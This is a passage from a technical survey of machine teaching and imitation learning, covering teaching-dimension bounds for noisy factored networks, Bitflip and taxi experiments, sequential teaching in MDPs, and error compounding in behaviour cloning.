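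A learner may need more inputs if its teacher doesn't choose them. Suppose it sees 000, then 100, 010 and 001. Each input after the first differs from 000 in one bit and reveals one new response. With n bits, the learner therefore needs n + 1 inputs in the worst case.

Walsh and Goschin state that having several parents per factor adds only a constant to the two examples, which is true if each bit is a parent of a limited number of others, but not for every network. Suppose there are six factors, each with a different pair of the bits a, b, c and d as its parents. The inputs must include all four combinations of each factor's parents, so if there are only four inputs, each combination occurs exactly once. Each of the four bits is then on in exactly two inputs. Four inputs can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so two of the bits must share a split. Those two bits are always equal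 or always opposite, so the inputs leave out the other combinations for the factor that depends on them.

Five inputs are enough, with a to d set to 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. If more bits are paired in this way, the number of inputs grows logarithmically with the number of bits.

*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) takes a simpler approach to the same scheduling problem. It groups factors that depend on no common variables, so that a whole group can share each input. The largest factor in a group determines how many inputs the group needs. Finding the grouping that needs the fewest inputs is closely related to *graph colouring*, the problem of colouring the points of a graph so that connected points differ. Under mild conditions, there are far fewer groups than factors. For the six pairs, this method gives three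 groups of four inputs each, or 12 in total. It doesn't find the five-input lesson because it never lets two factors that depend on a common variable share an input.

### When the bits respond at random

In a noisy network, the learner must predict a probability distribution over the whole next state. Its error is the total variation distance between its prediction and the true distribution, which grows with the number of factors. Suppose three bits always become 0, but the learner thinks that each becomes 1 with probability 0.1. The true probability of 000 is 1, but the learner predicts 0.9³, or about 0.73. The total error is therefore about 0.27, close to the sum of the three individual errors, 0.3.

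Since the total is never more than the sum, the teacher can guarantee a total error of ε by teaching each factor to within ε/n. H(ε, δ) grows as 1/ε², so this multiplies the lesson by n². With a constant number q of parents, Walsh and Goschin's NTD bound is of order

(n²/ε²) q ln(n/δ).

Suppose three bits have one parent each, with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Each bit then needs accuracy 0.1 in both of its conditions. Dividing δ among the six conditions gives 275 repetitions of each of the two inputs, or 550 examples in total. Without noise, two examples were enough.

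The factor n² comes entirely from measuring the error of the whole next state. Li and colleagues also combine learners for the separate factors, but they require accuracy ε for each factor on its own. For 100 bits with one parent each, at ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, meeting their standard would take 50 repetitions of each input, compared with about 499,000 for Walsh and Goschin's.

With early stopping, the teacher again has two strategies. In the parallel one, the teacher alternates complementary inputs and stops when every factor is within ε/(2n) of its true value. In the worst case this takes as many samples as the NTD bound, but on average it usually takes fewer.

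In the individual strategy, the teacher chooses inputs so that only one factor is in an unknown condition and the learner can already predict all the others. Later examples then can't undo what the learner has already learned. The learner must start out knowing at least one condition for every other factor. Teaching on the order of n conditions in sequence, each to accuracy ε/n, takes order (n³/ε²) q ln(n/δ) examples in the worst case. Walsh and Goschin give an average of order (n²/ε) q ln(n/δ).

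Apart from logarithms, these bounds depend on how many probabilities there are, how accurately the teacher must convey each one, and whether one example can help teach several of them.

| Lesson | Unknown probabilities | Accuracy for each | Several at once? | Examples, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, NTD | k | ε | no | k/ε² |
| Bandit, NTD with joint pulls | k | ε | yes | 1/ε² |
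| Bandit, individual NSTD, average | k | ε | no | k/ε |
| Network, parallel NTD | order n | ε/n | yes | n²/ε² |
| Network, individual NSTD, worst case | order n | ε/n | no | n³/ε² |
| Network, individual NSTD, average | order n | ε/n | no | n²/ε |

Both averages rely on the theorem about coins. For the hardest probabilities, its corrected version gives k/ε^(3/2) for the bandit and n^(5/2)/ε^(3/2) for the network.

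### The Bitflip experiment

Walsh and Goschin compared the strategies on a test problem called Bitflip. The state is a string of n bits, and there are two actions: one flips bit 0, the rightmost bit, and the other shifts every bit one place to the left and puts a 0 in bit 0. In a shift, bit i takes its new value with probability pᵢ and otherwise keeps its old one. From 101, a fully successful shift leads to 010, but if only the middle bit keeps its old value, the result is 000. The teacher must convey all the pᵢ.

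A shift reveals something about a bit only if the incoming value differs from the current one. For the parallel strategies, the teacher uses an alternating string ending in 1, such as 10101, so that every bit shows whether its shift succeeded. For the individual strategy, the teacher uses strings like 00111. Apart from bit 0, only the 0 next to the block of 1s has an uncertain outcome, because every other bit receives the value it already has.

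In this experiment the teacher could set the string freely before each shift. Over 500 runs with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the individual NSTD strategy needed the fewest steps at every size up to 100 bits. The parallel NSTD strategy came second, and the NTD strategy last.

In the bandit simulation, joint pulls needed fewer samples once there were enough arms, but here the parallel strategies never caught up. Adding arms doesn't change the accuracy required for each arm, so the joint lesson hardly grows, whereas adding bits raises the accuracy required for every bit. As a result, the NTD lesson and the average individual lesson both grow roughly as n², and the individual lesson keeps its advantage of about 1/ε. The stricter requirement also makes a parallel example more likely to disturb a bit that was already accurate.

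If every pᵢ is one half, the fair-coin calculation gives about 400 steps for the individual strategy on 10 bits, compared with 3,329 for the NTD. On 100 bits, the figures are about 35,000 and 460,800.

### Does each factor need accuracy ε/n?

Dividing ε by n is always safe, but often stricter than necessary, because the total error may be much smaller than the sum of the errors in the factors. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) compares two cases in which each of n independent bits has an error of 1/n. If the true probabilities are 0 and the estimates are 1/n, the total error is above 0.63 for every n. If the true and estimated probabilities lie on either side of one half, the total error is at most 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 bits. In general, the total error is at least a constant times the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

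Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. For n bits that all have true probability p and estimate r, the total error is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of

1, n|p − r| and √n |p − r| / √((p + r)(2 − p − r)).

The errors add up fully only when p and r are both very close to 0 or both very close to 1. But a coin that almost always lands on the same side is easier to estimate, because its average varies less. The bound of order n² combines the worst case for adding errors with the worst case for estimating them, although the two can't occur for the same coin.

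Results for learners without a teacher also suggest that n² is too high. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016) shows that on the order of 2^q n/ε² random samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to learn a network of n bits with a known structure in which each bit has at most q parents. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) extends this kind of bound to factors with more than two values, with a sample count that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. However, these learners only need to be accurate on the distribution their samples come from, while Walsh and Goschin's learner must be accurate for every input.

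The following new calculation shows that linear growth in n is also enough to meet Walsh and Goschin's standard. Suppose every bit has one parent and the teacher shows each of two complementary inputs t times.

If a bit becomes 1 with probability p in some condition, the squared error of its observed frequency, divided by p(1 − p), is 1/t on average. This quantity is never smaller than the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the observed and the true distribution, a measure of difference that adds up exactly over independent factors. There are 2n conditions, so the divergence for the worst input is at most 2n/t on average. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared total variation distance is at most half the divergence, which makes it at most n/t on average. The chance that the error exceeds ε for any input is therefore at most n/(tε²), and

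t = n/(δε²)

repetitions of each input keep this chance at or below δ.

In Bitflip, each bit has only one unknown probability, so repeating a single alternating string n/(2δε²) times is enough. For 100 bits, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, that is 11,112 examples instead of 460,800. Even without early stopping, this parallel lesson is shorter than the 35,000 steps of the individual strategy when every pᵢ is one half. The individual strategy could also use a looser accuracy, at least for probabilities near one half, and might then be the shorter of the two again.

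## What changes when the teacher must move through a Markov decision process?

In the Bitflip experiment, the teacher could set the string of bits before every shift without lengthening the lesson, but few teachers can do that. A teacher in an MDP can reach a state only through actions that lead there, just as a driving instructor who wants to show how a car handles on ice has to drive to the ice first. The learner watches every step, and each one adds to the length of the lesson, even if it shows the learner nothing new.

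### Lessons as routes

Walsh and Goschin call a lesson of this kind an *MDP teaching sequence*. It lists states, actions and rewards in order, begins in the MDP's start state, and contains only transitions that the MDP allows. The target concept c is whatever the learner doesn't know about the MDP: part or all of the transition function, the reward function or both. After the sequence, every consistent learner must have learned c. If c is stochastic, the learner's estimate only has to be accurate with high probability, as under the NTD.

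The *sequential teaching dimension* is the expected length of the shortest lesson for the hardest concept:

TD_S(C, M) = max over c in C of min over π of E[length of the lesson for c under π].

Here M is the MDP and π is the teacher's policy, which must produce a valid lesson for c. The length is an expectation because random transitions or labels can make lessons vary in length. The policy may be *non-stationary*, meaning the teacher can act differently on a second visit to the same state.

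A corridor of 11 cells, numbered 0 to 10, shows why that matters. Each end cell contains a box that either gives a reward or doesn't. The learner knows everything except which boxes give a reward, so the class has four concepts. The teacher starts in cell 3. Moving to a neighbouring cell or opening a box takes one step.

A teacher who could choose any state would need two examples, one for each box. In the corridor, the teacher walks three steps left, opens the box, walks ten steps right and opens the other, for a total of 15 steps. Starting with the right-hand box would take 19. The sequential teaching dimension is therefore 15, and 13 of those steps are walking. In cell 2, the teacher moves left on the way to the first box and right on the way to the second, so a teacher who always took the same action in the same state could never open both.

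The lesson also depends on what the learner already knows. If it knows that exactly one box gives a reward, opening the nearer box is enough, and the lesson takes four steps.

### How much does travel add?

If no trip between two states takes more than D steps, a teacher can show any example within D + 1 steps of the previous one. With exact labels, the sequential teaching dimension is therefore at least the ordinary TD and at most D + 1 times as large. For the corridor, these bounds are 2 and 22.

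With noisy labels, the number of steps spent travelling depends on whether the teacher can reopen a box without leaving it. Suppose each box gives a reward at random, and the teacher must teach both reward probabilities to within 0.1 with δ = 0.05. By the formula for bandits, that takes 220 openings of each box, or 440 in total. A teacher who can open the same box repeatedly needs 453 steps, only 13 more than the number of openings. If every opening sends the teacher back to cell 3, however, reaching and opening the left box takes four steps each time and the right box takes eight, for a total of 2,640 steps.

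Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this gap between getting samples on request and having to move through the MDP to collect them. The *diameter* D of an MDP is the longest expected travel time between any two states, using the fastest policy for each pair. They proved that in some MDPs, collecting B samples takes on the order of BD steps whatever the policy. Their algorithm comes close to this without knowing the transition function in advance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about BD + D^(3/2)S²A steps in an MDP with S states and A actions. The second term comes from learning the transition function, which a teacher who knows the MDP doesn't need to do.

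Walsh and Goschin left it to future work to turn their definition into a method for MDPs with random transitions. Research on exploration has since supplied part of the answer. In *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023) considered MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps, and asked how many of these episodes it takes to collect a required number of samples from each state-action pair. A policy visits each pair with some frequency per episode. Dividing the required number of samples by that frequency gives the number of episodes the pair needs, and the pair that needs the most episodes determines the total. The best policy minimizes this total, and a linear program can find it.

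Suppose each episode allows a trip to one of two rooms, trips to the far room succeed half the time, and the teacher needs 100 samples from each room. The best plan takes about 300 episodes and spends two thirds of them on the far room. Al-Marjani and colleagues proved that no method can do better on average, apart from a factor of 1 − δ, even if it knows all the transition probabilities. Their theorem takes the required numbers of samples as given, so it doesn't cover a teacher who stops early because the averages happen to be right.

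### What the learner can infer from the route

A learner that knows it has a teacher can also draw conclusions from the teacher's route. Walsh and Goschin's *subsequence teaching dimension* extends the STD to routes. As before, teacher and learner start from the shortest complete lessons for every concept. The learner looks for a stretch of a lesson that could belong to only one concept, and the teacher can stop once it has shown one.

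In one example, three corridors meet at a junction, each with a box five steps away, and the learner knows that exactly one box contains a reward. Each concept places the reward in a different box. The shortest complete lesson is to walk to the rewarded box and open it, which takes six steps. The lesson for each concept starts down a different corridor, so a learner that knows this can name the right box after one step, even though it hasn't seen a box opened and its observations are consistent with all three concepts.

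In the single corridor with two boxes, the same reasoning does not shorten the lesson. Whatever the boxes contain, the teacher's shortest lesson is to go left first and then right, so the learner can infer nothing from the direction and has to wait until the teacher opens the second box.

The order of the examples can be informative too. Under the NSTD, the learner receives an unordered collection of examples, but in a sequence it also sees which came first. Walsh and Goschin illustrate this with a biased coin, where the learner only has to decide whether it lands mostly heads or mostly tails.

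Suppose the coin favours tails but the first flip is a head. If the learner can't see the order of the flips, the teacher must keep flipping until there are more tails than heads. If the learner can see the order, the teacher flips once more and stops, whatever the result. The learner can infer from the second flip that the coin favours tails, because the teacher would have stopped after the first head if the coin favoured heads. For a coin that lands tails 60% of the time, the unordered lesson takes five flips on average and the ordered one takes 1.4. For a 51% coin, the averages are 50 and 1.49.

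The result of the second flip doesn't affect the learner's conclusion, so the lesson is close to a code. Like the NSTD's stopping rule, the lesson meets the standard of Zilles and colleagues, but it is extremely fragile. If the teacher stops after one head and someone else adds a flip, the learner reverses its conclusion.

When the learner has to estimate the coin's bias p, the order helps less. Each time the teacher continues, the learner can infer that p is more than ε/2 from the current average. Take ε = 0.1 and the sequence head, tail, head, head. The final average is 0.75, so when the teacher stops, the learner can infer that p is between 0.70 and 0.80. The teacher also continued after the third flip, when the average was 0.667, which rules out values from 0.617 to 0.717. This narrows the range to 0.717 to 0.80.

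Walsh and Goschin define the subsequence teaching dimension only for MDPs with deterministic transitions. The coin qualifies because only its labels are noisy, and every flip leaves the teacher in the same state. When movement is deterministic, the route depends only on the teacher's choices. If the floor at the junction were slippery, a teacher heading for the left corridor might end up in the middle one, and the learner could mistake the slip for a deliberate choice. The learner sees which action the teacher attempted, so it could still make some inferences. But the best lesson for a concept would be a plan covering every possible slip instead of one fixed sequence, so a definition that compares stretches of sequences would no longer apply.

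A probabilistic learner can avoid this problem by comparing how likely a given route is under each target. *Showing versus Doing* models an observer that treats a teacher's route as evidence about the rewards. The model also assumes deterministic transitions, but only for convenience.

The order of examples can matter even when the teacher doesn't have to travel to an example to show it. *Teaching Randomized Learners with Feedback*, an earlier paper by Balbach and Zeugmann, studies learners that behave at random and may have limited memory. For these learners, the same examples can work better in one order than in another.

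### Why the shortest lesson is hard to find

If the learner infers nothing from the route and transitions are deterministic, the teacher has to find the shortest route from the start state that contains a teaching set. Walsh and Goschin proved that this is NP-hard by showing that any method for it would also solve the *travelling salesman problem*, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

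The proof turns a map with whole-number distances into an MDP. Each city becomes a state, and a road of length 5 becomes a chain of intermediate states that takes five steps to cross, so the number of steps in any route equals its length on the map. The learner knows that the reward is 0 at every intermediate state but knows nothing about the reward in any city. A reward in one city gives no information about another, so if the teacher skips a city, at least two reward functions still fit what the learner has seen. A valid lesson must therefore visit every city, and the shortest one follows the shortest route that does so.

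The salesman usually has to return home, whereas the teacher can stop in the last city, but the problem is NP-hard either way. The conversion also creates a huge MDP if the distances are large, since a road of length one million needs nearly a million intermediate states. A proof of hardness can't enlarge the problem that much, but short distances are enough, because the travelling salesman problem remains NP-hard even when every road has length 1.

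In that case, the question is whether some route visits every stop exactly once. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) illustrates this with a delivery rider who has six stops and eight connections between them. A proposed route is quick to check, but finding one, or showing that none exists, may take a lot of backtracking. For the teacher, the stops are six states whose rewards the learner doesn't know. If the learner sees each state's reward on arrival, including the first, the teacher can finish the lesson in five moves exactly when such a route starts from the teacher's position.

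An efficient method for finding shortest lessons would therefore prove that P = NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to GeekRadar. A month earlier, OpenAI had proposed a refutation of the related *exponential time hypothesis*, but 陳 (2026) reported in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* that even a correct refutation wouldn't settle P versus NP. NP-hardness gives good reason to doubt that a polynomial-time method exists, but it doesn't mean that the search must take exponential time.

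Teachers who work through rewards face the same difficulty. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2021) proves this by encoding a version of the travelling salesman problem that allows one-way roads as a teaching problem.

Some problems about covering an MDP are easier. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) deals with deterministic MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps. Each requirement specifies a state, an action and the step at which the visit must happen. Finding the fewest episodes that meet all the requirements is a *minimum-flow* problem, like finding the fewest vehicles that can cover a timetable, and standard algorithms solve it efficiently. Because the step of each visit is fixed, there is no need to search over the order of the visits. If visits could happen at any step,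 deciding whether one six-step episode can cover six states would again be the delivery rider's problem.

### A heuristic in two stages

Since exact solutions may be infeasible, Walsh and Goschin propose an approximation that chooses the examples first and then the route. From the transitions that the teacher can reach from the start, the algorithm repeatedly picks the one that teaches the most parameters of the target, until the chosen transitions form a teaching set. The teacher then repeatedly goes to the closest example it has not yet shown and shows it, until it has shown them all.

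If movement is random, the teacher heads for the example with the shortest expected travel time, so the heuristic can run in any MDP. The heuristic finds the best lesson in the corridor with two boxes, but neither of its stages guarantees the best result in general.

A teacher who always goes to the nearest remaining example may have to run back and forth. Suppose the examples lie on a line, 1 and 5 steps to the right of the start and 2 and 10 steps to the left. The teacher goes to 1 on the right, 2 on the left, 5 on the right and then 10 on the left, which takes 26 steps. Going right to 5 first and then all the way left takes 20. Daniel Rosenkrantz, Richard Stearns and Philip Lewis showed in 1977 that, when distances are the same in both directions, the nearest-first route can be longer than the shortest route by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of stops.

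Nicos Christofides found a better method for such maps in 1976, one that never produces a round trip more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. According to *TSP integrality gap via 2-edge-connected multisubgraph problem under coincident IP optima* (2025), the first improvement on that guarantee took nearly 50 years and lowered the factor by only about 10⁻³⁶.

One-way moves cause a worse problem. If the nearest example lies behind a door that locks after the teacher, the heuristic sends the teacher through it, and the teacher can never show any examples left behind. Every example was reachable from the start, but the algorithm doesn't check whether the teacher can still reach the others after each move. A different order might have let the teacher show them all.

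The first stage selects examples without accounting for distance, so it picks one example 100 steps away that teaches three parameters over three examples beside the teacher that teach one each. It also doesn't account for what the learner will pick up on the way. If the walk to one example reveals what a second was meant to show, the teacher still visits the second.

A related problem, the *adaptive travelling salesman problem*, does have an algorithm with a proven guarantee. One of m scenarios determines which places on a map the salesman must visit, and he learns more about the scenario as he travels. *Approximation Algorithms for Optimal Decision Trees and Adaptive TSP Problems* (2010) gives an algorithm whose route is at most on the order of log² n log m times as long as the best route, where n is the number of places. The algorithm first plans a route that identifies the scenario, much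 as a learner without a teacher must identify a concept. A teacher already knows the target and only has to rule out the alternatives for the learner, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that an algorithm can plan travel and information gathering together.

For a learner that is merely consistent, an inefficient route only makes the lesson longer. A learner that draws inferences from the route can reach the wrong conclusion. At the junction of three corridors, a teacher who first steps into an empty corridor, perhaps to show that its box gives no reward, leads such a learner to conclude that the box does give one. Walsh and Goschin therefore require teacher and learner to share the approximation, so that the learner can work out which route the teacher would have taken for each target and interpret the actual route accordingly. This replaces the assumption that both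 sides are optimal with the assumption that both run the same imperfect program, down to details such as how it breaks ties between equally close examples.

### Teaching a taxi's preconditions

Walsh and Goschin tested the heuristic on the taxi in a five-by-five grid. The state consists of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a wall is to the taxi's right, whether the taxi and the passenger are in the same cell, and whether the passenger is in the taxi. Each action works only when its precondition, a conjunction of some of these facts, is true. The learner had to find these preconditions.

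A teacher who can choose any examples best teaches a conjunction by starting with a positive example in which only the relevant facts hold. The taxi can't always produce one, because the two *landmarks*, where passengers wait or get out, are in the bottom-left and top-right corners, so every successful pickup at a landmark happens beside two walls. After a pickup in the bottom-left corner, the learner can't tell whether the wall on the left was necessary. A pickup in the top-right corner, which has no wall on the left, shows that it wasn't.

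Under the TD, the teacher shows enough positive examples to rule out all the irrelevant facts, then shows failed actions to establish which facts are relevant. Under the approximate version of the STD, the teacher stops after the positive examples, because the learner can infer that every remaining fact is relevant. In each test, the taxi started in the centre, transitions were deterministic, and the learner already knew the preconditions of all the other actions.

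| Preconditions taught | Steps under the TD | Steps under the approximate STD |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 20 | 15 |
| Pickup and putdown | 23 | 17 |
| Movement | 37 | 27 |
| All actions | 63 | 45 |

Mutual reasoning shortens these lessons by 25 to 29%, a modest gain compared with the one for monotone conjunctions with free choice, where a single example replaces as many as n. The teacher can leave out the failed actions but must still drive to where the successful ones take place. For example, a taxi could drive to the passenger in one corner, pick her up, take her to the other corner, drop her off and pick her up again. That would take 15 steps, as many as the pickup lesson in the table, and 12 of them would be driving.

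Under the TD, teaching putdown along with pickup takes only three more steps than teaching pickup alone. Combining these two actions with movement saves no steps, since the separate lessons take 60 steps in total and the joint lesson takes 63. Giving the separate lessons one after the other would also require returning the taxi to the centre in between, which takes at most four steps from anywhere on this grid.

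The teacher collected positive examples in the corners, because a corner rules out several irrelevant facts at once. It also took advantage of how the problem was encoded. The pickup action takes a taxi, a passenger and a landmark as arguments, and the teacher can give most of them in the wrong order. Asking the passenger to pick up the taxi fails, which shows the learner that certain relations matter. A human instructor would gain little from such examples, and an encoding that fixed the type of each argument would exclude them, so some of the step counts may depend on how Walsh and Goschin encoded the problem.

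The experiment used a grid of only 25 cells, with one starting position and no noise. The learner was idealised, and nobody tested whether a person or an existing learning program would draw the same conclusions from these routes. Nor were the lessons compared with the shortest possible ones, although the problem is small enough to do this in part. The pickup lesson contains at most 20 examples, and a computer can find the exact shortest route through a fixed list of that size by building it up from the best routes through smaller sets. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 63 steps are unavoidable and how many are due to the heuristic.

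### Bitflip without free resets

Walsh and Goschin returned to Bitflip for a noisy test, but now the teacher could change the string only by flipping bit 0 or shifting. The string had ten bits, and the shift was uncertain for only two, the middle bit and one near the end. The learner had to estimate the shift probability for each of those two bits.

| Strategy | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
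| Parallel NSTD | 362 |
| Individual NSTD | 870 |
| Parallel NTD | 14,610 |

Early stopping again makes the largest difference. Without it, the parallel lesson is about 40 times as long. Of the two NSTD strategies, the individual one took fewer steps when the teacher could set the string freely. Now the parallel strategy takes less than half as many steps as the individual one, even though every other action is a flip that shows the learner nothing new.

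The dynamics suggest one reason. To test the middle bit on its own, the individual strategy needs a 0 in that bit and 1s in all the bits below it. If the shift fails, the bit stays 0, and flipping bit 0 restores the string. If the shift succeeds, the bit becomes 1, and the teacher has to shift in 0s from the right until one reaches the middle, then fill the lower bits with 1s again. These extra steps were unnecessary when the teacher could set the string directly.

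The number of uncertain bits may matter just as much. When only two averages have to be right at once, unlearning rarely delays the parallel strategy for long. With ten uncertain bits, unlearning would happen far more often, but the individual strategy would also have more strings to rebuild. Walsh and Goschin's test changed both the effort of setting the string and the number of uncertain bits, so it can't separate their effects. Running the sequential version with all ten bits uncertain would separate them.

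## Is watching an expert a good way to learn?

An expert's demonstration can teach a *model* of the environment (how it responds to actions and what rewards it gives), a *policy* (what to do in each state), or a *reward function* (what the expert is trying to achieve). In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) inferred rewards from demonstrations because it is hard to write down how to trade off everything that matters in tasks such as driving.

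The number of examples depends heavily on which of these the learner needs. Teaching the model of a ten-armed bandit took about 60,700 pulls, whereas a single pull can show the best arm to a learner that knows that only one is best. This learner can ignore the payout because it knows the teacher will pull the best arm. But if that arm later breaks down, it doesn't know which of the other nine to try, whereas a learner that knows the model can choose the next best.

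Walsh and Goschin teach the learner a model rather than a policy because, in large structured environments, a model usually has far fewer parameters. Bitflip with 20 bits, for example, has 20 shift probabilities but more than a million states, and a policy must give an action for every state.

### What experts leave out

Watching an expert can be a poor way to learn the model. Walsh and Goschin give the example of billiards, where a strong player plans each shot so that the next one is easy. Someone who only watches strong players will rarely see a difficult shot.

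The other example is a version of Bitflip that pays a reward only when every bit is 1. The optimal policy is to flip bit 0 if it is 0, and otherwise to shift. If the string starts as all 0s, this policy fills it with 1s from right to left, and each bit beyond bit 0 stays at 1 once it becomes 1. Such a bit therefore provides no more useful samples after its first successful shift. If shifts succeed half the time, an episode gives an average of two useful samples per bit, and the chance of getting more than m for a given bit is 1/2^m. For a bit that shifts successfully 90% of the time, the average is only 1.1.

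The NTD lesson for ten bits took 3,329 steps when the teacher could set the string freely, and each step gave a useful sample of every bit. When every shift probability is one half, the expert's episodes average 28 steps, so collecting as many samples by watching the expert takes about 1,660 episodes, or nearly 47,000 steps.

The same episodes can teach the policy very well. Suppose the learner knows that the expert flips when one particular bit is 0 and shifts otherwise, but not which bit it is. If the expert flips in the state 1111111110, it must be the last bit, because every other bit is 1. The learner can identify the policy from that single step, but learns nothing from it about the shift probabilities.

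### Learning enough to match the teacher

A learner that only has to do as well as the expert can leave much of the model unlearned. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post, summarises a method that Abbeel and Ng presented in 2005. The learner builds a model from a human's runs, plans with it and tests the plan. If the plan works badly, the learner adds the new experience to its data and plans again. Under certain assumptions about the environment, it eventually performs nearly as well as the human.

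*Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) extended this idea and connected it to mistake bounds. In its protocol, the learner first attempts an episode. If the teacher thinks it could have done better than the learner, it performs the task from the same starting state, and the learner sees the teacher's states, actions and rewards. The paper measures difficulty by the number of demonstrations the learner needs in its lifetime, counting only those in which the teacher's policy really was better by more than ε.

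Each such demonstration happens when the learner's model contains a mistake. Suppose the model values the learner's policy at 5. The learner chose the best policy it could find, so the model values the teacher's policy at 5 or less. If the teacher's policy is actually worth 8, the model is wrong about something that happens under that policy, and the demonstration will probably reveal it. If the learner's policy is actually worth 2, the model is wrong about something that happens under the learner's policy, and the learner will probably discover this by itself. So an algorithm that makes only a limited number of mistakes before its predictions are right needs a limited number of demonstrations.

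Demonstrations make some tasks feasible that would be impractical without a teacher. A lock with 20 two-position tumblers has more than a million settings, and each failed attempt rules out very little. One demonstration reveals a setting that works. If some tumblers don't matter, the simple learner for conjunctions can identify them, and Walsh and colleagues show that it needs at most n demonstrations for n tumblers. Without demonstrations, that learner might never open the lock, because it predicts failure for every setting it hasn't seen succeed, and those predictions give it no reason to explore.

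A mistake bound allows for the worst order of examples, and an expert following a fixed policy may happen to produce that order. Walsh and Goschin therefore argue that, for the noiseless network of n bits with one parent each, a learner can need on the order of n examples from such an expert, compared with two from a teacher who designs the lesson.

### Choosing which states to demonstrate

When the target is a policy and the teacher can choose any state, one demonstration per state is enough. If every assignment of actions to states is possible, one per state is also necessary, because the learner can't infer the right action in one state from the right action in another. Zhang and colleagues found the same number, S steps for S states, for a learner that estimates the long-run value of each action, if the teacher can override the learner's actions and choose its next state.

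A learner that considers only certain policies can generalise from fewer states. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game on a board of six slots. Each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, which differ in their number of edges. The rule is to take the diamond with the most edges or, if several tie, the rightmost one. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards, since at least one slot must be filled. The learner scores each slot by a weighted sum of its position and its number of edges, and takes the slot with the highest score.

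Two boards are enough to teach the rule. Suppose the kinds of diamond have three, four, five and six edges. On one board, the teacher takes the right-hand one of two identical diamonds, which shows that the weight on position is positive. On the other, the teacher takes a four-edged diamond in the leftmost slot over a three-edged one in the rightmost, which shows that one extra edge outweighs five positions, the largest possible difference in position. Any weights that satisfy both conditions give the right answer on every board.

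This is a teaching dimension because the lesson works for every consistent learner of this kind and no shorter lesson does. Bharti and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of states is NP-hard here too. They also gave an efficient method whose lessons are at most about log(A − 1) times as long as the shortest possible, where A is the number of actions.

### Copying an expert's own runs

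Most experts perform whole runs of a task and don't pick states for their teaching value. The simplest way to learn from such runs is *behaviour cloning*, which treats each state as an instance and the expert's action as its label. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out how well this method can perform. Their episodes last H steps, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the right action in a state may differ from one step to the next. The learner sees N runs, copies the expert wherever it can and guesses elsewhere.

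For an expert whose actions aren't random, the learner behaves exactly like the expert until it reaches a state that none of the N runs visited at that step. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at a certain step with probability p. The chance that all N runs miss it and a new run does not is p(1 − p)^N, which is never more than 0.37/N. Common states have almost certainly come up before, and rare ones seldom come up at all. With S states and H steps, the chance of meeting anything unfamiliar is therefore at most 0.37SH/N. The learner may then earn nothing for the rest of the episode, so its expected loss is at most

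0.37 SH²/N.

For 100 states and 10,000 runs, this bound is about 9 points out of 50 when episodes last 50 steps, and 37 out of 100 when they last 100 steps. The bound quadruples when the length doubles, because a longer episode has more opportunities for a first error and more reward left to lose after it. Researchers say that such errors *compound*. In billiards, a novice who misses may face a position that the expert's play never produced.

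Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm can improve on SH²/N in the worst case. In their worst-case environment, any action other than the expert's leads to a dead end with no reward, and some states are so rare that N runs are likely to miss many of them. Letting the learner ask the expert for advice during its own episodes doesn't help, because a learner that ignores the advice ends up in the dead end, where there is nothing more to learn. It learns the most by following the expert, which gives it the same data as watching the expert would.

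A learner that already knows the transition probabilities can learn a policy from fewer demonstrations, because it can work out how to recover after an error. Their method for this case splits the expert's runs into two halves. It copies the expert in states visited in the first half, and elsewhere chooses actions so that its visits match those in the second half as closely as possible. This reduces the bound to order SH^(3/2)/N. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that an efficient algorithm can achieve this bound, and that the exponent 3/2 can't be lowered in general for three or more states.

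### Do errors have to compound?

If the right action in a state can change at every step, the learner in effect has H separate policies to learn. Most practical systems instead use the same policy, or at least the same parameters, throughout an episode. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this sharing makes a large difference.

When policies aren't random, the main argument treats each whole run as one example. Suppose a wrong policy would disagree with the expert somewhere in a run with probability q. It agrees with all n of the expert's runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−qn). If there are |Π| candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the runs has

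q ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

A learner following such a policy takes the same actions as the expert until their first disagreement, so a disagreement is as likely in the learner's runs as in the expert's. If the total reward for an episode is at most R, the learner's expected loss is at most qR. The length of the episode affects this bound only through R and |Π|.

For 100 states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies that don't change over time. With 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, q is at most 1.4%, regardless of episode length. If the policy can change at every step, ln |Π| is H times as large. If each step can also give a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the factor H² returns, which is consistent with the earlier lower bound.

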